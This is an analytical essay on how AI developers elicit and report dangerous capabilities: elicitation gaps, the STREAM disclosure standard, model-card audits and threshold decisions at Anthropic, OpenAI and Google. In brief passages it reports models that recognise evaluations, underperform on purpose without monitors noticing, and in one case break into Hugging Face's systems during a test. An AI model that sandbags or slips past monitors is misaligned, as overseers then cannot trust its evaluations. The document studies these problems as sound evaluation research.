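A natural standard for elicitation is that testers should draw out at least as much capability as a likely attacker could. OpenAI's framework aims at this, and Anthropic adopted a version of it in 2024. The effort required depends on the threat, so a developer worried about a lone amateur needs to do less than one worried about a well-funded weapons programme.

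Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a programme with millions of dollars. The RNA design task, one of the tests for that threshold, gave Mythos 5.1 a GPU, two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the next version. At that price, the tokens for one attempt would cost no more than $40, and a million dollars would buy 25,000 times as many. No programme would spend its whole budget this way, but the test gives little idea of what the model could do with even $4,000. More resources probably help, since Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a larger budget and earlier attempts to learn from.

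Attackers also outnumber testers. Google warns that others may put "significantly more effort" into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 unlocks much better performance. A team that tries 500 prompts has a 22% chance of finding one that works. If outsiders try 20,000 after the release, at least one of them will almost certainly find one and can share it with the rest. They also have months or years to search, and can use techniques that nobody knew at the time of the test.

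Developers also have the advantage of better access. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a claim of adequate elicitation may be defensible for misuse if testers can fine-tune a model without safety training while the public can only use a monitored service. A small team with that access might learn more than thousands of outsiders who keep running into refusals.

A developer's advantage of having better access to its model disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and it shrinks if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. When Bowen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, so a customer could have removed the model's refusals. A developer that relies on this advantage therefore has to show that its access is better, and its case that its tests were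 adequate depends partly on how well it protects the weights from theft.

The adversary standard doesn't work for harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative. With no human attacker to match, testers would have to find something close to the model's true limit. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify claiming that testers had done so. They propose that regulators should require developers to list such assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate.

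### The numbers that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tried to set the effort in advance by reserving 1% of compute for elicitation. If that meant 1% of a $100 million training run, the testers would have had $1 million of compute. An auditor could have checked the amount, but not whether the testers had used it well.

The policy's sixfold buffer meant, roughly, that a model should be far enough below a threshold that one with six times the *effective compute* would still not reach it. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with improvements in the algorithms that use it. In Anthropic's later illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at that rate a sixfold margin would last about ten months.

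When Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with the duty to match likely adversaries in October 2024, it also replaced the buffer with a requirement that testers informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer a model needed. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

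Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that it had not fully followed the first version of the policy in several instances. Some tests had not used chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-n, which the company called "basic elicitation techniques". Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. At the time, this could take as little as one extra sentence in the prompt. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and staff had used rough predictions instead.

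The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it was now tracking the gaps. This judgement may have been right, especially if the models were far below the thresholds, but readers have to trust the company on this because the log entry doesn't include an estimate of how many points the techniques the company left out would have added.

The episode supports Anthropic's complaint about fixed numbers, since its staff did not know how to show that they had met the buffer. But the fixed number was also useful, because Anthropic could identify the missing buffer as a shortfall only because the policy specified "sixfold". Under a general duty to match adversaries, the same tests might have passed as a reasonable judgement about what adversaries would do. Omitting chain-of-thought prompting would have been a failure under either rule, because any attacker could have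 used it.

### How large the elicitation gap is

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a developer obtains and the best score the same model could achieve. Nobody knows that best score, so researchers can only measure the difference between a weaker attempt and a stronger one, which gives a lower bound on the weaker attempt's elicitation gap.

Barnett and Thiergart cite METR's 2024 guidelines for eliciting AI capabilities and a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, who concluded that developers can significantly improve those capabilities without expensive retraining. The main consequence for thresholds is that a model's abilities can keep growing after its developer has finished training and testing it, as people find better ways to use it.

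Results from 2026 show that the gap varies widely. Changing how the scaffold handled memory almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and with a larger token budget, the longest hacking tasks the best models could complete were seven times as long. Refusals lowered Astra's score on one biology test by up to 27 points. But removing refusals added only 0.03 to its score on the coronavirus test, and extra tokens did little to improve scores on healthcare questions. A developer therefore has to measure the gap on the tests it relies on, rather than apply a standard correction such as adding 20 points to every score.

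Developers can record how the score changes as staff effort grows, much as AISI did with token budgets. Suppose a team gets 30% after one week of work, 40% after two, 45% after four and 47.5% after eight. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the score would level off at 50% if the pattern continued. A flattening curve like this is much better evidence than a single score with an assurance that the testers tried hard.

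Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose, which makes a low score even weaker evidence of low capability. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without the monitors detecting it.

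## What model reports disclose about their settings

To correct for these differences, readers of a model report would need to know which settings the developer used and how much each one changed the score. If a developer reports a hacking score and a tight token limit, for example, a reader can tell that the score is probably too low, but not by how much. To show that, the developer would also have to publish results with a higher limit, or at least say how many runs hit the original one.

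### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard list of what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. The eight authors included staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They also took comments from 23 outside experts, some of whom worked at AI companies. The list has 28 criteria in six groups:

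| Group | Criteria | What a developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that each test concerns, the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, any departure from the test designer's method, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods for drawing out capability |
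| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other settings |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a stricter version for full credit. For the model version, the minimum is to say which variants the developer tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, full credit also requires an estimate of how much the tested variants differ in capability from the released model. For safeguards, the minimum is to name the active ones and say whether testers tried to get around them. Full credit requires a measure of that effort, such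 as hours of work, and the developer should also disclose how much refusals affected the test.

The third elicitation criterion covers most of the remaining settings. At a minimum, the developer states how it prompted the model, whether it used a method such as best-of-n, and which tools and scaffold the model had. For full credit, the developer also describes how staff designed the prompts, what data they used for any fine-tuning, the limit on tokens or time, and the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

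The criterion on other settings, in the performance group, is the most useful one for a reader who wants to correct a score. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard settings, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers. Another of their invented examples treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. If that cut-off applied here, only the first two scores would count as such evidence, and readers could see that the verdict depended on the settings. They still couldn't tell how much of the last gain came from the larger budget and how much from picking the best answer, because both changed at once.

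STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest, detailed account of a weak test. The standard helps outsiders judge whether testing was adequate and whether two results are comparable, but it makes adequate testing and comparable results more likely only if somebody acts on the reports.

### The audit of three 2025 reports

Reed and colleagues found the differences between versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) while applying STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. Only one analyst made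 the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three reviewed it later.

The audit counts the 28 criteria as 23, apparently because some are alternatives. For example, a developer that uses human graders doesn't have to answer the questions about automated ones. The number of criteria that apply also varies from test to test.

| Model report | Published | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
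| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 on a set of long-form biorisk questions |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The three companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those at least one earned full credit. On the VCT, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. A reader needs both to judge whether a model has overtaken the experts.

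No report met the other seven criteria, even in part. These included the one on elicitation methods, so no developer had given even the minimum list of prompts, sampling methods, tools and scaffolds for any of its chemical and biological tests. Many reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but too little to show whether a score was close to the model's limit.

Another unmet criterion was *falsification*, a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI already set indicator scores internally, and Anthropic published a mark for each test, but neither explained what combination of results would have changed its verdict. Without such a statement, a developer can explain away any high score after seeing it.

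The developers also published no sample questions. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A test that short is also imprecise, since a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

The audit may make the industry look more open than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. Some others had published no report on their flagship model or had written too little about these tests to assess. The audit is also harsh in one respect, because it grades the three reports against STREAM, which didn't exist when they came out. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. They recommended repeating the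 audit on later models, since three reports from one spring can't represent current practice.

### Longer reports, few shared results

Reports have since grown very long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 of them in September 2026 for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems. The reports contained about 476,000 words in total, or some 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index that condenses each report into a trading card, has since grown to 28 models.

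Model reports contain "relatively little clean, head-to-head evidence", according to Campsie and colleagues. Developers often choose different tests or run the same test under different settings. Some reports contain dozens of numerical results and others only a handful. Campsie and colleagues base their judgement on a close reading of the reports and don't count how many tests any two developers share.

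*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides counts of how often settings are disclosed, though for AI testing in general. Its online tool merges published results into one database, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. (EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, is a separate project.) The tool checks whether each result comes with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, that is the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. Tests of agents also require the scaffold, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run.

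At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring rule. The token limit was missing for 95.6%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were always missing, although AISI's experiments show that such limits can strongly affect hacking scores. Developers disclosed less than outside testers in the 180 cases where both had reported the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic items, while the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

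These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a blank may mean only that nobody copied the setting from a 30,000-word report. But a setting that is so hard to find is not much more useful to people comparing models than one that is missing.

The results on comparability are also discouraging. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so it could not be checked against another. Among the few pairs with several sources, 7.2% had scores that diverged by more than the tool's limit of 5%. That share rises to 52% (94 of 181) in the groups where different organisations had reported the same measure. The limit does not account for chance, so some of these gaps may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same test. Results that came only from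 developers were most common on general and agent tests, and rare on safety tests. Scaffolds and budgets matter most in agent tests, so results from a second source would be especially valuable there.

Even a benchmark's name can mislead. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, but in their database that score is from MATH-500, a smaller set of questions.

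### When reports appear and how they change

When a developer publishes its report after releasing a model, outsiders cannot question the release decision before the public can use the model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a short model card, which an expert on AI governance criticised as meagre. The version that Reed and colleagues audited followed on 27 June, about three months after the launch.

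That spring, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, according to Fortune, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publishing its main reports on launch day, including its report on Astra on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version on 17 November. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, the week of their release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on 13 October, and the full report on the model dates from the same month.

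Google's practice still leaves some doubt about which models a report covers. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, so a later model in the family might not get its own, even if Google had tuned it for a field such as cybersecurity. This question comes up often because families grow quickly. Google launched Carbon, another Gemini 4 model, four weeks after the Argon post (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

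xAI and Meta started from further behind. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published shorter cards before then, including xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Meta has moved on from the Llama 4 card to a *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its Muse Spark model. That report is among those examined in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which argues that an outsider should be able to trace a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the reader gets only "a summary of institutional judgement".

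Launch-day reports can contain errors in the settings. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected its report to say that the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at "high" reasoning effort rather than "max". It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several charts, which matters because the two have different safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI list such changes at the front of their reports, so readers can see what is new. The Grok 4 card has only a "last updated" date on its first page.

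Developers also build new products on a model after its report comes out. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The original tests used different scaffolds, so their scores may understate what a user of dots could do.

### What the 2026 reports state

The biology sections of the 2026 reports answer STREAM's questions better than those of 2025 did, but still incompletely. OpenAI now prints an indicator score beside each of its tests for the High biological threshold, which partly addresses the audit's complaint about falsification. OpenAI also counts refusals in two ways, which gives readers a range for Astra's score, but it doesn't report the number of attempts.

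Anthropic reports the number of attempts, the time limit and the token limit for its RNA design task, which is close to what STREAM requires for full credit. For the VCT, it doesn't report how many runs it averaged. xAI doesn't make clear which version of the VCT it used to test Grok 4.20. Each company could add the missing detail in one sentence.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about a page on elicitation, and separate sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed. The elicitation section covers every domain, so it has room only for a general approach. The prompt, token limit and number of attempts for each test would have to appear with the results.

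Results can depend heavily on which variant of a model was tested, and a report can name the variant in one line. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, so readers don't have to guess how a snapshot differs from the product. Even variants with the same weights can behave in opposite ways. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards. An early variant without the outer biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time, as did all the variants with full safeguards. Readers could not have interpreted a refusal rate from these tests without knowing which variant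 produced it.

SecureBio also gives its timetable, as STREAM recommends developers do for their own results. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the launch. In its principles for such work, SecureBio says its policy is to disclose which configurations it could use for each test and to say publicly if its access was insufficient. A developer could adopt the same rule for its own testers.

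### Why developers withhold details

Each developer decides how much to publish beyond what the law requires, and some of the reasons for secrecy are good. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help an attacker do the same. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Prompts and scaffolds that improve a model's performance are worth money to competitors.

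Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* shows where the developers themselves would draw the line, because it reflects discussions among the Forum's member companies. It sorts information into three tiers:

- *Public:* the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main results, the study's limitations and one sample question, with any hazardous details removed.
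- *Trusted experts and government agencies:* full threat models, detailed methods, and "model enhancements" such as scaffolds and fine-tuning.
- *Private:* specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions.

Under this scheme, much of the information a reader would need to correct a score belongs in the middle tier. According to a footnote, many experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement. The footnote suggests that developers could still publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

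Publishing a prompt that defeats a model's refusals is dangerous, so developers have good reason to keep it secret. But the number of attempts, the token limit and the share of questions refused are almost useless to an attacker, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published some of them without apparent harm. Fear of misuse therefore can't explain most of the gaps in the 2026 reports. Time pressure and habit may explain more of them, since developers write the reports on commercial schedules.

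Redaction can address part of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues include a mock question with the pathogen, the genes and most of the protocol blacked out. A reader can still see that the model has to write a step-by-step laboratory procedure, and an accompanying note gives the question's difficulty as about average for the test. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one sample question carries little risk of leaking the test, because the others stay private. The Forum's public tier also allows for such an example, so its members had already accepted the practice in principle, but none of the three audited reports included one.

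STREAM accepts an *attestation* for details that are too sensitive even in redacted form. The developer shows the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the model report that it has seen the information and that the elicitation was sound. An expert who has read the prompts and the records of failed runs can vouch that the developer tried hard enough, and readers who trust the expert can rely on that. Attestations are less useful for comparing results across developers, because someone would have to rerun the test to find out how the same model would have scored with another company's scaffold.

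How much a developer should reveal may also depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders can't object to a weak prompt or a tight token limit that they never see. When a model has crossed a threshold, the details are more hazardous to publish and readers need them less, because the developer has already accepted that the model needs stronger safeguards.

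## From test scores to a threshold decision

At all three companies, executives and committees weigh test scores together with other evidence to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. How much discretion they have affects how much the evaluation settings matter and what outsiders can check.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI ties its threshold decisions most closely to test scores, but a model that exceeds an indicator score only "may have reached" the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group could discount a high score if the answers had leaked into the training data, or a low one if the model was tested with a poor scaffold.

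The framework doesn't specify how many indicator scores a model has to exceed. In biology, Astra exceeded three of the four for the High threshold if its refusals count as successes, and two if they count as failures. OpenAI counted them as successes and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. It added that studies of how much the model helps people in a laboratory might change the conclusion.

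The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, predicts that these checks will do little and advises readers to "model OpenAI as doing whatever leadership wants".

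At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the capability threshold, and the company may move the alert threshold afterwards. This can be sensible if a closer look shows that the model is still well short of the dangerous level, because an alert that goes off for every later model is of little use. But if Google moved an alert from 40% to 60%, a model that scores 55% would no longer prompt a closer look, so anyone comparing two model reports needs to know whether the alert has moved.

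Anthropic sets no indicator scores in its policy. Instead, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a written Risk Report. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that these reports appear every three to six months. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve a report if the decision depends partly on how much the models add to existing risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

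### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a developer sets an indicator score of 50% on a group of hacking tasks. Its staff run a new model once on each task with a basic scaffold, and the model solves 20%. A second team allows four attempts at each task and builds a better scaffold, which raises the model's success rate to 35% per attempt. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, the model now solves 1 − 0.65⁴ of them, or about 82%.

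| Attempts per task | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 49% | 73% |
| 4 | 59% | 82% |

The better scaffold alone would not change the verdict, because 35% is still below the indicator score. Extra attempts would change it, though the model needs four of them with the basic scaffold and two with the better one.

The 82% figure is for equally hard tasks, and a mix of easy and hard ones would lower it. If the model had a 70% chance on each attempt at half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, it would score 49.6%. That is just below the indicator score, and a second run of the same test could easily produce a score just above it.

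A committee that sees only the 20% score has little reason to worry. If the members know that the score came from one attempt with a basic scaffold, they can ask for a stronger test. They can use their judgement to correct for poor settings, but only if somebody tells them what the settings were and they have some idea of how much the settings matter.

### From listed tests to a burden of proof

Anthropic has tried three ways of making this decision. Its first policy, from September 2023, specified tests in advance, including particular tasks for measuring a model's autonomy. This made departures easy to identify. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring it to amend the text first.

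Neither departure looks dangerous. The company used the extra three days to improve its elicitation, and the new tasks may well have measured autonomy better. But both also show how a detailed rule can discourage good testing, since the staff would have followed the rule more closely by running worse tests on time.

The second version, from October 2024, put the burden of proof on the staff. They had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic kept this approach in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, and required four things:

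- a convincing account of the most likely and most harmful threats;
- test results that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with a check that a low score was not the fault of the test;
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful help from a model without refusal training;
- an informal forecast of how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round.

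The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold and move to the stricter safeguards, while testing whether the model needed the next level up.

A weak test therefore helps the developer less under the 2024 rule. The 20% in the example would count in the model's favour under a simple score rule, but here it should count for very little, because the staff have not shown that an attacker with a better scaffold would also fail.

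### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic used the rule eight days after version 2.2 took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards. These were stricter protections against misuse and theft than any it had applied before. For every earlier model, Anthropic had clearly ruled out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. It could no longer clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help.

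OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. In June it described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI cited this as a precedent when it announced its concerns about Astra. In July ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, became the first model it treated as High in biology, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

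Both companies had prepared the safeguards before they made the decision, so they could be cautious without withholding the product. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had anticipated "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out a risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. During that period, the exact score matters little as long as the company keeps the safeguards on.

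### From a burden of proof to a general argument

The affirmative case became harder to make as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling out this threshold with confidence was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

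Anthropic responded to the doubt by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If the model had passed the threshold, the policy would have required a similar analysis of the risks from a model that pursues its own goals. The company therefore did part of what the policy requires above the threshold, while maintaining that the model was below it.

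Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. The remaining AI research threshold, a doubling in the speed of progress, is much higher. Williams and Freund list the other main changes. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it no longer commits to making an affirmative case. It now recommends that all developers give a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

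Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that competitors might not slow down with it. It also thought that specifying safeguards for capabilities far in the future was too rigid. The third reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had passed a high threshold, because that finding could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. Someone who stands to lose from a high score also has little reason to look for a scaffold that would raise it. If a high score no longer stops a release, staff may be more willing to find and report it, though the finding then has less effect.

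Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for Anthropic to be open about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, and they value the new reports. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The policy requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report.

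In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is much harsher. He argues that the old safety levels were meant to force the company either to do the expensive thing or to admit that it hadn't. In his view, a company that only needs to convince itself can always produce an argument if the release matters enough. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not want OpenAI, Google or Meta to judge theirs.

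His objection also applies in part to the old policy. The two executives who now approve the Risk Reports used to judge the affirmative case, and they could have accepted a weak one. But if they found the case inadequate, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. As Mowshowitz reads version 3.0, nothing in it prevents a release while the company works on a better argument.

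### What became of OpenAI's halt rule

OpenAI's framework has a firmer rule for models that reach Critical, its highest risk level. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes the High standard in detail but does not define the Critical one, which ailabwatch criticised when the framework came out. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

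OpenAI had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and let the rest continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development, rather than halt it, until it had the right safeguards.

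On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other jobs had to wait. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also said it would revise the framework, most of which dated back to 2023.

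The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI was applying the halt rule. The company later connected the pause with a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

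OpenAI therefore never stopped all development of Astra, and its announcements from 7 August to 1 September don't mention the halt rule. Whether it broke the rule is harder to say, because the wording allows at least two defences:

- The rule applies to a model that *reaches* the Critical level. Until 1 September, OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out.
- The halt ends when OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it has not finished building them. OpenAI listed new security controls on 7 August.

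The second defence is weaker because a list of controls for one model is not obviously the general standard that the framework called for, and OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework later that month. The first defence fits the text better, but it would let a developer keep saying that it "cannot rule out" a model's capability until the safeguards are ready, so the halt would never begin. With Astra, the "cannot rule out" stage lasted 25 days.

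OpenAI did act on a broader requirement in the same framework, which calls for extra safeguards while developing any model that has reached the Critical threshold or that the company expects to reach it. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but that the strictest sentence in its policy had no visible effect.

### The judgement behind Astra's classification

The finding that Astra was Critical also depended on judgement. OpenAI names no indicator score for the Critical level in its account of the cyber tests. It warned that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

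The expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system provided more direct evidence. Astra worked at very high effort, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise it but not give it ideas. Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, it gained control within 12 hours.

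Irregular, the outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold specifically concerns hardened systems, so OpenAI could have cited this result to keep Astra at High, but it gave more weight to what its own experts had seen.

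Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web. The targets also differed, and Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened". A developer that relied only on Irregular's tests could have reached the opposite conclusion in good faith.

### The same ability under other policies

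Anthropic has no hacking threshold to compare such results with. Even version 2.2 only listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed further assessment. Its description included the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits, which Astra achieved. Version 3.0 no longer mentions cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removal, and suggest that it may now consider such risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic's models would have passed every test.

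Anthropic still took precautions with Mythos, its strongest hacking model. It released a safer version in June 2026, and its head of product management told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, that it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed.

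Both companies therefore restricted customers' access to the strongest hacking abilities, though only OpenAI gave its model a formal cyber classification. This difference may matter little in practice while both companies are inclined to be careful. It would matter more if one of them came under pressure to relax its restrictions, because Anthropic could do so without reclassifying anything.

Google's formal threshold for cyberattack has only one level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for that level without reaching the level itself. With a single level, Google would have to give a model like Astra the same classification as a much weaker one that had only just begun to add significantly to the expected harm. OpenAI would class the weaker model as High at most and Astra as Critical, and the two classes carry different duties. Comparing the companies'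 labels would therefore be a poor way to tell which of their models was better at hacking.

### Does precaution make settings matter less?

If a developer applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule a capability out, it gains nothing from running a weak test. A low score from a poor scaffold does not rule the capability out, so the safeguards still apply. The developer also has a reason to test harder, since only a thorough test could show that the safeguards are unnecessary. On this view, inconsistent settings are much less of a problem than they appear.

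The 2025 decisions support the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI had already decided to act despite uncertainty, so a few more points on a virology test would not have changed which safeguards their customers got.

But somebody still has to decide when a low score is low enough to rule a capability out. Let *s* be the score, *t* the indicator score and *g* an allowance for the capability that the test failed to draw out. A cautious developer applies safeguards when

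*s* + *g* ≥ *t*.

A developer that looks only at the score sets the allowance *g* to zero. In the worked example, *s* is 20 and *t* is 50, so an allowance of 30 points would trigger safeguards and one of 20 points would not. The committee has to choose between them by estimating how much a better scaffold and more attempts would add. In the example, these changes added 62 points, which few people would guess from a score of 20%.

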